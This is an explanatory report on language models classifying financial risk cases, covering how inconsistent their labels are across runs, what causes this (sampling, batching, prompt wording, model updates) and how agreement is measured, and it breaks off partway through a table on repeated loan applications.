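# Whether language models should make financial risk decisions, given how inconsistently they classify

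## Financial risk decisions and what it means to delegate them

Financial risk decisions are the judgements that banks, lenders and investment advisers make about whether a customer, payment, loan or investment is too risky to accept as it stands. Most involve choosing one label from a short list, such as "escalate" or "dismiss" for a suspicious payment. Anything that assigns such labels is a classifier. For decades the classifiers in finance were people or fairly simple computer programs. Firms now also use language models, which are trained on text and answer written prompts. A language model can process the documents a human analyst would read and return a label within seconds. But it can also return a different label when given the same documents again, which is a large part of why people doubt that it should decide such cases by itself.

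Anti-money-laundering work shows the problem most clearly. Money laundering is the disguising of criminal proceeds as legitimate money. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2022) cites an estimate by United Nations officials that it amounts to 2.1% to 4% of the world economy. International standards require banks to know who their clients are and how risky they are, and to watch for suspicious behaviour and report it, but they leave the word "suspicious" vague.

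### The path of an alert

Suppose the owner of a small café opens a business account at an American bank. The bank checks her identity documents and asks what the business does and how much cash it expects to take in. Based on her answers, the bank gives her a risk rating, often just low, medium or high, which helps determine how often staff will check that the information is still accurate.

Some months later she deposits $9,500 in cash, then does the same four more times within two weeks. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so launderers split large sums into deposits below that amount. The bank's monitoring software has a rule for this pattern, which produces an alert, a signal that a transaction or customer needs a closer look. An alert is weak evidence, because legitimate transactions can also trigger one. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*,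 the US banking regulators' joint manual for examiners, gives the examples of a house sale, an inheritance and a gift, which can all depart from a customer's usual pattern.

An investigator opens the account records and the customer file, may search the news, and recommends for or against a report. One person or a committee then decides whether to dismiss the matter or file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. The bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. This period begins when a review gives the bank reason to think the activity is suspicious, which may be well after the alert. The bank is not allowed to tell the café owner that it has reported her.

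In the manual, the regulators call the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and direct examiners to focus on the bank's process rather than on individual decisions. The bank does not have to establish that a crime took place, because that is law enforcement's job. Two competent investigators could therefore disagree about the café without either breaking a rule. A dismissal may also leave little record. Guidance published by NCUA (2025), the regulator of US credit unions, encourages firms to record why they did not file but does not require it, and a short statement is usually enough.

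### When the truth becomes known

Jensen and Iosifidis point out that banks generally hear little about what became of the reports they filed. Dismissed alerts get even less attention afterwards. Laundering also has no direct victim to complain, so it can stay hidden longer than card fraud, and most of it is never confirmed. Checking whether a classifier was right about the café usually means comparing its label with an investigator's decision, which is a proxy for the truth.

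Some mistakes are easier to detect in lending. A lender predicts whether a borrower will repay, and missed payments begin to show within months whether an approval was a mistake. A mistaken refusal stays hidden because the lender never sees whether the rejected applicant would have repaid. Traditional credit models use structured data such as financial ratios and payment history. Golec and AlabdulJalil (2025), in *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk*, reviewed 60 papers and found language models attractive mainly for analyzing text from analyst reports, news and company executives' comments.

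An investment adviser has to match a product to the client's goals and tolerance for loss. *Leveraging Large Language Models in Finance*, by Bagattini, Brière and colleagues, lists chatbots that tailor recommendations in this way among the emerging uses recorded at a June 2024 workshop of finance and technology experts. The investment's results eventually become known, but they are weak evidence of whether the advice was good, because a fund can gain or lose money whether or not it suits the client. Judging the advice therefore requires going back to what the adviser knew about the client when giving it.

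### How a language model becomes a classifier

The rule that caught the café owner is an if-then statement written by an expert. It is easy to explain and always gives the same result for the same deposits, but it is crude. Jensen and Iosifidis cite evidence that more than 98% of the alarms in anti-money-laundering systems can be false.

A second kind of classifier learns from past cases that people have already labelled. It estimates a probability,

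F(x) = P(y = 1 | x),

where x stands for the recorded features of a transaction and y = 1 means that the transaction ought to go into a report. The system raises an alarm when F(x) reaches a threshold that the bank has set. A lower threshold catches more laundering and produces more false alarms.

Eddin, Bono and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*, built a model of this kind to sort the alerts that a bank's rules had already produced. They had about half a million alerted transfers from roughly one year, each labeled by whether it had ended up in a suspicious activity report. From these they computed features such as the total an account had sent in the past week and the number of accounts it dealt with. They trained and tuned the model on the older 70% of the period and tested it on the most recent 30%, where it could remove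 80% of the false alerts while keeping over 90% of the true ones. Relying on labels also has drawbacks. Investigations are slow, so the newest cases have no label yet, and the model learns to predict the bank's past reporting, which may have missed suspicious activity.

A language model needs no labelled cases from the bank, although the bank can supply some. Someone describes the task in words, attaches the case file and lists the permitted answers. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026), the file for each money-laundering alert contains the rule that fired, the surrounding transactions, the customer's profile, the relevant passages of the bank's policy and any notes on similar earlier cases. The model returns a label (dismiss, monitor or escalate), a confidence score and a written rationale whose main claims must each cite an item in the file. The paper presents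 the system as support for an analyst and tests it on synthetic transactions, because banks keep real ones confidential.

A language model generates its label as text. It computes a probability for each possible next fragment of its answer, and software picks one fragment after another, often partly at random. This is one of several reasons why a second run can produce a different label. To get a probability for the whole case, an engineer can have the model write a figure in its answer or read off the probability the model gave to the word "escalate". The two numbers may differ, and neither is necessarily a good estimate of the chance that the café owner is laundering money.

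### Four degrees of delegation

A bank that brings such a model into the path of an alert can hand over more or less of the decision.

| Degree | What the model does | Who settles the case |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Summarises the file or writes the text of a report | An investigator, who chooses the label unaided |
| Recommending | Proposes a label, usually with reasons | An investigator, with the proposal in view |
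| Deciding with review | Sets the label | The model, unless a reviewer changes the label before it takes effect |
| Deciding alone | Sets the label, which takes effect at once | The model |

Drafting and recommending are both forms of decision support. Recommending and deciding with review are the easiest to confuse, because in both a person looks at the model's output. If that person does nothing, a recommendation leaves the case open, but a decision with review leaves the model's label in force.

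The same system can also have different degrees of autonomy in different cases. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) uses "semi-autonomous" for systems that make a range of decisions on their own and involve a person when a decision is critical or ambiguous. In alert work, the model's label often determines whether a person reviews the case. If investigators look only at the alerts the model escalates, the model alone decides which alerts to dismiss, even if the bank describes the whole arrangement as human review.

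The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a similar spectrum, from assisting people, through recommending and preparing actions, to executing them within agreed limits. It was summarising the *Mills Review*, in which the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, reports that firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

Most firms have not yet gone far in delegating decisions to language models. In 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA asked firms about AI agents, which are language models that carry out several steps by themselves, such as searching records and acting on what they find. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the firms that completed the full survey used agents for decision support. Some 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions,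 and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These shares overlap, evidently because firms could report more than one kind. Most of the agents had little to do with risk decisions, and the most common uses were office productivity and coding. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within the coming year, for sensitive steps such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), only 105 firms answered the full survey, and the results describe those firms, not the whole sector.

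### Ten thousand alerts

How much a bank risks at each degree of delegation depends on the kinds of error the classifier makes. Suppose, for example, that a bank's rules produce 10,000 alerts, of which 300 deserve a report. This proportion is realistic, since fewer than 3% of the alerted accounts in the data that Eddin and colleagues used were suspicious. Suppose also that a classifier labels each alert "escalate" or "dismiss" and is right on 90% of the alerts that deserve a report and 90% of those that do not. The 90% is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic.

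| | Deserves a report | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 270 | 970 | 1,240 |
| Dismissed | 30 | 8,730 | 8,760 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of alerts deserving a report that the classifier escalates, here 270 out of 300, or 90%. Specificity is the share of the remaining alerts that it dismisses, here 8,730 out of 9,700, also 90%. Precision is the share of the escalated alerts that deserve a report, here 270 out of 1,240, or about 22%.

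Precision is so much lower because a tenth of the 9,700 undeserving alerts is 970, while nine tenths of the 300 deserving ones is only 270. Precision therefore changes with the mix of cases even when the classifier stays the same. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a data set from a US institution in which only 34 of 6,113 alarms led to a report. At that rate the same classifier would have a precision of about 5%.

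Even at 22%, the model would considerably reduce investigators' work. They would open 1,240 files instead of 10,000, and roughly one in five would deserve a report, up from one in 33. But the model would also dismiss 30 alerts that deserved a report. An investigator who reads the files could still find these if the model only recommends dismissals, but no one would review them if it decides dismissals alone. Because laundering so rarely comes to light later, the bank may never learn that it missed them. The table covers only alerts, so it also leaves out any laundering that never set off a rule.

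### Consistency, accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is how often the label matches the truth or the best stand-in for it. The classifier in the example is right on 9,000 of its 10,000 alerts, an accuracy of 90%. A program that dismissed every alert would catch no one but be right on 9,700, an accuracy of 97%. Jensen and Iosifidis therefore consider accuracy a poor measure when the cases that matter are rare.

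Consistency is how often a classifier gives the same case the same label when it judges the case again, and a change of label on an unchanged case is a flip. A classifier can be consistent and still be wrong. The program that dismisses everything never flips, and a language model that escalates the café owner's file on ten runs out of ten is wrong each time if her takings are honest. Accuracy can also stay the same when labels flip. A second pass through the 10,000 alerts could produce exactly the totals in the table with different alerts behind them, leaving accuracy at 90% while many customers get a different answer.

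Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score consistency in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run each task several times, take the share p of runs that succeed, compute (2p − 1)² and average the result over all tasks. A task that succeeds on every run or fails on every run scores 1. A task that succeeds on nine runs in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds on five in ten scores 0.

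A well-calibrated system is right in about 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence. Suppose the example classifier marked each of its escalations "90% sure", which might seem reasonable for a system that is right nine times in ten. Only 22% of those escalations deserve a report, so the stated confidence would be far too high, and an investigator who trusted it would start each file expecting guilt. Calibration matters most to a bank that wants people to see only the doubtful cases, because the stated confidence then determines which files anyone opens.

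## Why the same case gets different answers, and how often

Suppose a bank sends the café owner's file to a language model on Monday and again on Tuesday. The first reply is "dismiss" and the second is "escalate", although her deposits have not changed. This can happen even when the request and the model are identical. It is more likely when the prompt, the model or the evidence has changed, and the bank does not always know about such changes.

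### Random choice of words

When software picks the next fragment of a model's answer at random, it first turns the model's raw scores into probabilities,

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where z_i is the score of fragment i, the sum runs over all possible fragments, and T is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature shifts probability towards the highest-scoring fragment. At temperature zero the formula no longer applies, and the software takes the highest-scoring fragment every time.

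Suppose that at temperature 1 the model gives "escalate" a probability of 55% and "dismiss" 45% for the café owner's file. Two runs will then disagree about 50% of the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45). Lowering the temperature to 0.2 raises "escalate" to about 73%, but two runs still disagree about 39% of the time. If the probability of "dismiss" were 99% at temperature 1, two runs would disagree only about 2% of the time. Sampling therefore mostly flips borderline cases. Many models also write some reasoning before the label, and a different word early on can change the rest of the answer.

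Research on "LLM judges", language models that grade or compare other models' answers, shows that inconsistency varies widely from case to case. Like sorting alerts, this task requires the model to read a text and pick a label. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models repeatedly judged the same 29 comparisons at temperature 1. On many comparisons the verdict never changed, but each model had a flip rate above 20% on eight of them, and GPT-4.1-mini's reached 56% on one reasoning question.

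### Rounding and other customers' requests

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but identical requests can still produce different text. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long addition depends on the order of its terms. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of a blog post by the AI lab Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding eliminates the 0.1, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

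The order can change from one request to the next because suppliers process several customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware divides up the arithmetic. Batch size changes with the load on the server, and Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison (2025), gives this as the main reason nearly all hosted language models give different answers to the same request. The label on the café owner's file can therefore depend on how busy the supplier was when the file arrived.

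The rounding differences are tiny, but they can decide which of two fragments with nearly equal scores ranks first, and every later fragment builds on that choice. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) reports the lab's demonstration, in which a model with 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training) received the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. The paper also reports that in September 2025 Anthropic traced random anomalies in the output of its Claude models to a software fault that affected only certain batch sizes.

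Engineers can remove much of this variation. Thinking Machines published code that keeps the arithmetic the same whatever the batch size, and a bank that runs a model on its own hardware can fix the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, audited an experimental system that monitors Bitcoin transactions for money laundering. They sent the language model 600 requests twice with matching seeds, and all 600 pairs of replies were identical, even though the temperature was above zero. But when the same model ran on two different machines with matching seeds, the labels agreed on 97.5% of 479 paired requests.

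How often these small numerical differences change the label depends on how close the case is to the dividing line. This is easiest to see in "decision models", which return a verdict and its probability. In a test reported in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one such model, Jev, graded the same set of chemistry answers five times. Its probability was identical in all five passes for only 4% to 36% of items, depending on the question format. Yet only about 3% of items changed verdict, and all of them had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a similar pattern for five decision models that each judged 50 items twice. Four gave the same verdict both times on every item, and the fifth did so on 96% of items, though the probabilities shifted slightly.

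A bank that sends a case to an investigator whenever the probability of suspicion exceeds, say, 20% should expect inconsistent answers on cases near 20%, rather than near 50%. Changing the threshold changes which customers get inconsistent answers.

### Wording, order and missing pages

When compliance staff rewrite a prompt, a small change in the instructions can alter how the model weighs the evidence. Chaughule and colleagues tested this with written cases based on known laundering patterns. They attached an invented risk score to each case and changed only the score, from 0.10 to 0.90. The system's own prompt told the model to match its verdict to the score's risk tier. Under that prompt, the share of cases Llama 3.1 8B flagged was 96 percentage points higher at 0.90 than at 0.10. Under a prompt that called the score an uncertain estimate, the difference was 48 points. For Qwen2.5 7B,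 the difference fell from 86 points to 9.

The order of the options in a prompt also affects the answer. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested a group of LLM judges that picked the better of two answers, both by repeating runs and by reversing the order of the answers. On one test set, individual runs of Qwen 3 8B matched its majority verdict 99.5% of the time. Swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 18.9% of the items in that set and 36.7% of those in another, JudgeBench. A bank that always listed the options in the same order would see almost perfect consistency from such a model and wouldn't learn that many of its labels depended on that order.

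Newer models are much less sensitive to order. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict on 3.5% of items in the first set and 2.0% in the second, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 3.8% and 2.2%. The options in an alert prompt are labels rather than competing answers, so order could have a larger or smaller effect there.

Some cases tend to get inconsistent answers whichever model classifies them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested eight decision models and five language models from 2026 on altered prompts. Largely the same prompts made both kinds of model change their answers, with a correlation of 0.95.

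Answers can also differ because the model did not receive the whole file. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, and software may cut off the rest without a warning. Chaughule and colleagues at first left this limit unset, so the server chose one according to its available memory. When they reran 120 cases with a limit of about 4,000 tokens (the fragments in which a model reads text), the model returned no verdict on 70% of them. With a limit of about 32,000, it returned a verdict on every case. They found that the truncation had cut off part of the model's instructions, which made the model appear to play no part in the system's decisions.

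### New versions and different models

Suppliers often replace their models, and a bank that requests "the latest version" gets the replacement without changing anything itself. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* requested the latest version in its main experiment and did not record which version answered. A separate stability check on the same day did record the version, and the same one answered all 2,250 requests.

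*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) describes a real credit application whose result changed when the model was updated. The experiment's policy was to approve applications with a risk score below 0.45, refer those scoring from 0.45 up to 0.55, and deny those scoring higher. The first version of the model scored the application at 0.5580, which meant denial. The second scored it less than a hundredth lower, at 0.5488, which meant referral. Each version's result could be reproduced using that same version. A lender that ran the current version twice would therefore find no inconsistency, but it could no longer reproduce its original decision.

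Replacing one model with another can have much larger effects, as sanctions screening shows. Banks compare their customers' names with official lists of people they may not serve. Most matches are coincidences, and an analyst clears them by comparing dates of birth and spellings. For *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) created 12,200 fictional customers, some based on people from the UK and EU lists and others innocent. Name-matching software raised the alerts, and three language models that a bank could run on its own premises judged them at temperature zero with a fixed seed. All three were given the same written policy, which allowed them to dismiss an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was someone else.

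| Model | Innocent customers escalated, of 1,653 | Listed people missed, of 1,097 | Main cause of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 206 (12.5%) | 21 | Treated small date differences as conflicts |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 86 (5.2%) | 24 | Dismissed alerts against its own assessment |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7 (0.4%) | 17 | Treated variants of a name as different names |

The three models missed similar shares of listed people, between 1.5% and 2.2%, but DeepSeek escalated 206 innocent customers while Gemma escalated seven. The miss rates leave out 21 test customers whose dates of birth Huyut had generated incorrectly. A bank that compared the models only on how many listed people they caught would have little reason to prefer one over another, even though its choice would affect how many needless files investigators received.

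The models also missed different people. Of DeepSeek's 21 misses, 20 were customers whose recorded date of birth had a small discrepancy, such as a swapped day and month, which the policy expressly allowed. Gemma's errors mostly involved changed word order or typing mistakes. Changing models would change which kinds of listed people are missed, even if the total stayed about the same. Huyut ran each alert only once per model, so the experiment does not measure how often a model would change its answer to the same alert. But the run-to-run variation that other studies have found is far too small to explain the gap between 206 and seven.

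Similar gaps appear when models judge financial news. In *Frontier Financial Judgement* (2026), AI agents had to recognise information that might move a stock. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna were almost equally accurate on the important events, at 63.8% and 63.4%. But on items chosen as noise, Terra's false-alarm rate was 5.1% and Luna's was 14.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 1.0% and Claude Opus 4.8's was 24.9%. *Frontier Financial Judgement* reports these rates as approximate because they were inferred from how the agents ranked the items.

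Numerical scores also vary between models. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes a system that searches for negative news about a person and produces a risk score. All three models tested clearly separated people on a US sanctions list from people with no known problems, whose average scores stayed below 0.03. But the average for sanctioned people was 0.86 with Grok 4.1 Fast and 0.73 with GPT-4.1-Mini. A bank that set its alert threshold at 0.8 while using Grok would probably miss many of the people it had been flagging if it switched to GPT-4.1-Mini, even though both models distinguish the two groups well.

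### Agents that gather their own evidence

An AI agent generates its search requests as text, so sampling and rounding can change what the agent reads, and two runs may judge different evidence. The order of the documents can also matter. In earlier tests, Khatchadourian and Franco found that temperature zero did not give repeatable answers, partly because the search software returned passages in varying order, and they had to impose a fixed order.

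*AMLBench* (2026) shows that an agent's answer can depend heavily on what it keeps from its searches. Four models had to trace funds in a case involving the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, with the same clues, tools and limit on rounds. OpenAI's Sol found 2.19% of the relevant transfers in its searches, and OpenAI's Astra found 1.95%. Astra's final submission included 52% of the relevant transfers it had found, while the other three models each included less than 5% of theirs.

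For each model, between 87% and 95% of the transfers it submitted were correct. An investigator who checked any one submission would therefore find mostly sound evidence, but could not tell how much the agent had seen and left out. The experiment compares different models, not repeated runs of the same model, so it does not measure a flip rate.

Earlier scores can also shape the evidence. In the Bitcoin system that Chaughule and colleagues audited, an investigating agent received another program's risk score before it collected evidence for the language model that gave the verdict. When the researchers hid the score from the language model, the evidence still revealed it through details such as how many wallets the agent had looked up and whether it had run out of steps. From those details alone, a statistical model could rank a high-scoring case above a low-scoring one 80% of the time, compared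 with 50% for guessing. A different score would have produced a different case file for the same transaction.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of consistency is raw agreement, the share of cases that get the same label on both of two runs:

P_o = (cases with the same label on both runs) / (all cases).

Suppose that two runs over 1,000 alerts each flag 30 of them, and that 15 alerts are on both lists.

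| | Run 2 flags | Run 2 dismisses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 flags | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Run 1 dismisses | 15 | 955 | 970 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The two runs give the same answer on 15 + 955 = 970 alerts, or 97%, but the second run misses half of the alerts that the first run flagged. Raw agreement is high because both runs dismiss almost every alert. Two programs that each flagged 30 alerts at random would match on about 94%.

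Cohen's kappa subtracts this agreement by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Here P_e is the agreement one would expect if the two runs were unrelated but kept their overall rates of flagging. Each run flags 3% and dismisses 97%, so

P_e = 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9418,

κ = (0.97 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) ≈ 0.48.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa of 0.48 describes what flagged customers experience much better than 97% does.

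Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If each run had flagged 500 alerts and the two had again disagreed on 30, raw agreement would still be 97%, but P_e would be 0.5 and kappa 0.94. Comparing kappa between a task with rare labels and one with balanced labels can therefore mislead. Kappa is undefined for the program that dismisses every alert, because P_e is 1 and the formula divides by zero.

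Two runs cannot show how the inconsistency is spread over the cases. On average, the model would produce the table above if it independently flagged each of 60 alerts half the time and always dismissed the other 940. It would also do so if it always flagged ten alerts, independently flagged each of 80 others a quarter of the time and always dismissed the rest. The difference matters to a bank because the model reliably flags some alerts only in the second pattern. Many repeated runs would show which pattern is right.

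Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to any number of runs. If n runs judge case i, and n_ij of them choose label j, then the share of pairs of runs that agree on that case is

P_i = (Σ_j n_ij² − n) / (n(n − 1)).

For a case that gets "escalate" nine times and "dismiss" once, P_i is (81 + 1 − 10) / 90 = 0.8. The average of P_i over all cases replaces P_o. The chance term becomes P_e = Σ_j p_j², where p_j is label j's share of all labels across every case and run. The last step is the same as in Cohen's formula.

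### How often labels flip on financial text

The largest repeat-run study in finance is *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models* (Wang and Wang, 2025). Wang and Wang ran five kinds of task 50 times over 50 days with three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) and collected more than 3.4 million outputs. The texts included company reports, financial news and statements by the US central bank's interest-rate committee.

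The models were very consistent when choosing between two labels. When GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini judged whether a sentence was about the future, Fleiss' kappa was above 0.93, and more than 92% of sentences got the same label on all 50 runs. When they judged whether a text was positive or negative in tone, kappa was above 0.94. Kappa fell to between 0.86 and 0.91 when the models sorted the committee's statements into several classes. More classes create more boundaries that a case can fall near, so a bank that offers "monitor" as a third option between "dismiss" and "escalate" may get less consistent answers. Forecasts of company earnings varied more, especially those from the less advanced models.

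Newer models were not always more consistent. GPT-4o gave the most stable forecasts, but GPT-3.5-turbo was more consistent than the later GPT-4o-mini on the committee's statements. Voting over several runs also raised consistency.

Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more models with fewer repeats in *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*. They had 14 models classify the tone of 1,350 financial news articles five times each. Depending on the model, all five labels matched on 90% to 98% of articles, so 27 to 135 articles received more than one label. Expensive models were hardly more consistent than cheap ones from the same family.

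These figures are close to Wang and Wang's 92%, but agreement across all 50 runs is a much harder test than agreement across five. A consistency figure therefore means little without the number of runs. If a model escalates a case nine times in ten, two runs will agree 82% of the time, five runs will all agree 59% of the time, and 50 runs will all agree about 0.5% of the time.

Megahed and colleagues also compared the models' labels with those of a commercial news service, and the two matched 76% to 88% of the time. When the task was to predict how the market actually moved, none of the models did better than chance, despite their high consistency.

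Wang and Wang also compared the models with several human experts who had labelled financial news sentences for tone. The models were more consistent than the experts on over half of the sentences and less consistent on fewer than 9%. Even on sentences where the experts disagreed significantly, the models' agreement stayed between 96.8% and 98.3%.

This comparison favours the models more than it should, because it sets agreement between different experts against agreement between repeated runs of the same model. It would be fairer to compare the experts with a panel of different models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that two language models from 2026 agreed on 90% of verdicts in its more general judging tasks. Near-perfect agreement may also be undesirable on a sentence that experts read in different ways, since a model that always gives it the same label provides no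 hint that the sentence is ambiguous.

### Identical words and identical labels

Khatchadourian and Franco, of IBM, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They gave five models three tasks: answering questions from banks' annual filings, drafting structured messages to clients and writing database queries. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, for a total of 480 runs. At temperature zero, two small models, Granite-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, gave identical output every time. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B did so in only two of 16 runs (12.5%). On the questions about filings, the figure was 75% for Llama-3.3-70B and 56% for Mistral-Medium-2505.

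The test for these percentages was exact. Khatchadourian and Franco computed

d = (edits needed to turn one output into the other) / (length of the longer output)

and counted two outputs as identical only if d was zero. By this standard, "The customer's deposits appear structured" and "The customer's deposits seem structured" are inconsistent, even if both come before the label "escalate". Wang and Wang would count those two outputs as full agreement, because they compared only the labels in their classification tasks. A long answer also contains hundreds of places where one word can differ, whereas a label contains one or two.

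Results for the same model under both standards support this explanation. In *Reliability without Validity*, GPT-OSS-120B chose between two answers instead of writing a long one. Its individual runs matched its majority verdict 97% of the time on one test set and 96% on the other. The tasks differed from IBM's, so the comparison is loose, but a model can evidently make the same choice quite reliably even if it rarely repeats its exact words. Consistency also varied by task within the IBM study. At a temperature of 0.2, the database queries stayed stable, while the share of identical answers to questions about filings fell to between 25% and 75%.

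Which standard a bank needs depends on how it will use the output. An exact match matters if an examiner must be able to regenerate a decision letter word for word. For sorting alerts, the label matters most, followed by the facts in the rationale. Khatchadourian and Franco therefore also count "factual drift", which occurs when two outputs cite different sources or contain different figures. Changing a loss from $1.00 million to $1.05 million barely alters the text, but it could change an investigator's view.

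Their broader claim, that small models are consistent and large ones are not, rests on limited evidence. Getting 16 identical outputs out of 16 is compatible with a true consistency rate as low as about 81%, at 95% confidence. Only one of the five models had as many as 120 billion parameters. The models also came from different makers and ran on different services, and either difference could have produced part of the gap. Wang and Wang found no steady relationship between a model's sophistication and its consistency.

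A final label can hide inconsistency in the steps before it. Chaughule and colleagues reran a published system called RiskTagger, in which a language model grades how suspicious a cryptocurrency address is. They replaced the original model with a small Llama model and ran it twice on identical inputs. The grade changed for 21 of 40 addresses, but the final label changed for at most two, because the system's code turns every grade of suspicion into the same label. A firm that used only the label would find this system stable, but one that sent the highest-graded addresses to its investigators first would get a different queue on each run.

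### Repeatable scores that experts do not share

Some risk work uses scores instead of labels, and consistency then means how little a score changes across repeated runs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this at Visa Research in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*. Card networks sort merchants into more than 800 categories, which carry different risks of fraud and disputed payments. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Perplexity Sonar, GPT-5.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote explanations of what makes a category low or high risk. The same five models then scored all the explanations from 0 to 10 on criteria such as accuracy and completeness, with ten runs each at a temperature of 0.7.

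The reported variation between runs was small. In one example, GPT-5.1 gave Claude's explanations an average score of 9.02, with a standard deviation of 0.12. When the researchers hid which model had written them, the average was 8.90 and the standard deviation 0.17. Differences between the models were larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own work 0.77 points above the average that the other models gave it, while GPT-5.1 scored its own work 0.33 points below.

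Twenty-six experts from the payments industry scored the same explanations, and the models' scores averaged 0.46 points higher than theirs. That gap is several times the run-to-run variation in the GPT-5.1 example. A bank that averaged ten runs would get a very steady score that was still too high by the experts' standard. Even so, four of the five models produced risk rankings that matched patterns in real payment data moderately to strongly, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.77.

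The figures for variation between runs may be unreliable. The paper describes the ten runs as independent, but its scoring instructions are for the model to carry out ten passes itself and report their average and standard deviation. If the published figures come from such replies, they are the model's own account of how much its scores vary. It would be sounder to send the request ten separate times and calculate the spread from the replies.

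### What is known about newer models

Most of the models in these studies are now old. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o are several generations behind OpenAI's current models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Megahed and colleagues tested, has had many successors. The five models in the Visa study are more recent, but newer models have surpassed them too.

Most repeat-run tests of models from 2026 use general judging tasks. In *Reliability without Validity*, individual runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the model's own majority verdict 98% to 99% of the time. From Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of verdicts that changed when the answers were reordered fell from 7.4% to 4.1% on one test set and from 14.6% to 8.5% on the other. But consistency between repeated runs with the order unchanged also fell slightly.

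In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the language model Luna did a harder task, grading 82 items twice on ordered scales, and gave 71 of them (87%) the same grade both times. This was only a spot check, but it is consistent with Wang and Wang's finding that agreement was lower with more classes.

There is less evidence on risk cases themselves. Huyut used models from 2026 but ran each alert only once, while Chaughule and colleagues repeated their runs but used older and mostly small models. So none of the figures above can be taken as the flip rate of a current model on a particular bank's alerts. Even a rate of 3% would affect 300 of the 10,000 alerts in the earlier example, as many as deserved a report. The effect would depend on whether those 300 were clear dismissals or cases close to escalation.

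## Does inconsistency rule out delegation?

Even a low flip rate can seem like a good reason not to let a language model make financial risk decisions by itself.

1. A firm must treat like cases alike.
2. A firm must be able to explain its decisions and defend them later.
3. A model that gives the same file different labels does neither.
4. Nothing that fails in these ways should decide a case by itself.

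It follows that a model that classifies inconsistently should not decide financial risk cases by itself. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must reject at least one of the four premises, and each is open to challenge. The fourth, if applied strictly, would also disqualify human investigators.

### What a rerun changes

The harm is easy to overlook because it barely affects a bank's overall figures. Take the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, with 1,240 escalations and an accuracy of 90%. Suppose the model escalates each of 800 alerts (8%) half the time, and labels each of the other 9,200 the same way every time. If the bank runs the model again, about 400 alerts will change label, roughly 200 in each direction.

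Because the changes nearly cancel out, the two runs will typically differ by only about 20 escalations and 0.2 percentage points in accuracy, since the model is right on about half of the coin tosses each time. A manager who compared only the totals would think nothing had changed. But the second run would dismiss the alerts of about 200, or one in six, of the 1,240 customers whose alerts the model escalated the first time.

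Some of the laundering cases the model misses also change from run to run. If 3% of the coin-toss alerts deserve a report, the same rate as in the whole set, that makes 24 alerts. The model misses about 12 of them on each run, but only about six on both runs.

The 8% figure is an assumption, and it is probably high for a simple choice between two labels, because labels rarely changed in Wang and Wang's two-label tasks.

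### Applying again until the answer is yes

If a model classifies the same application inconsistently, a borrower can exploit it by applying more than once. Suppose an application that the lender should refuse has a 20% chance of passing on each independent try. The chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or 49% for three tries. Sound applicants also benefit from retrying, but they have less to gain. The table assumes 900 sound applicants, who have an 80% chance of passing on each try, and 100 bad ones. Everyone keeps trying until they pass or run out of tries.

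| Tries allowed | Sound applicants approved | Bad applicants approved | Bad share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
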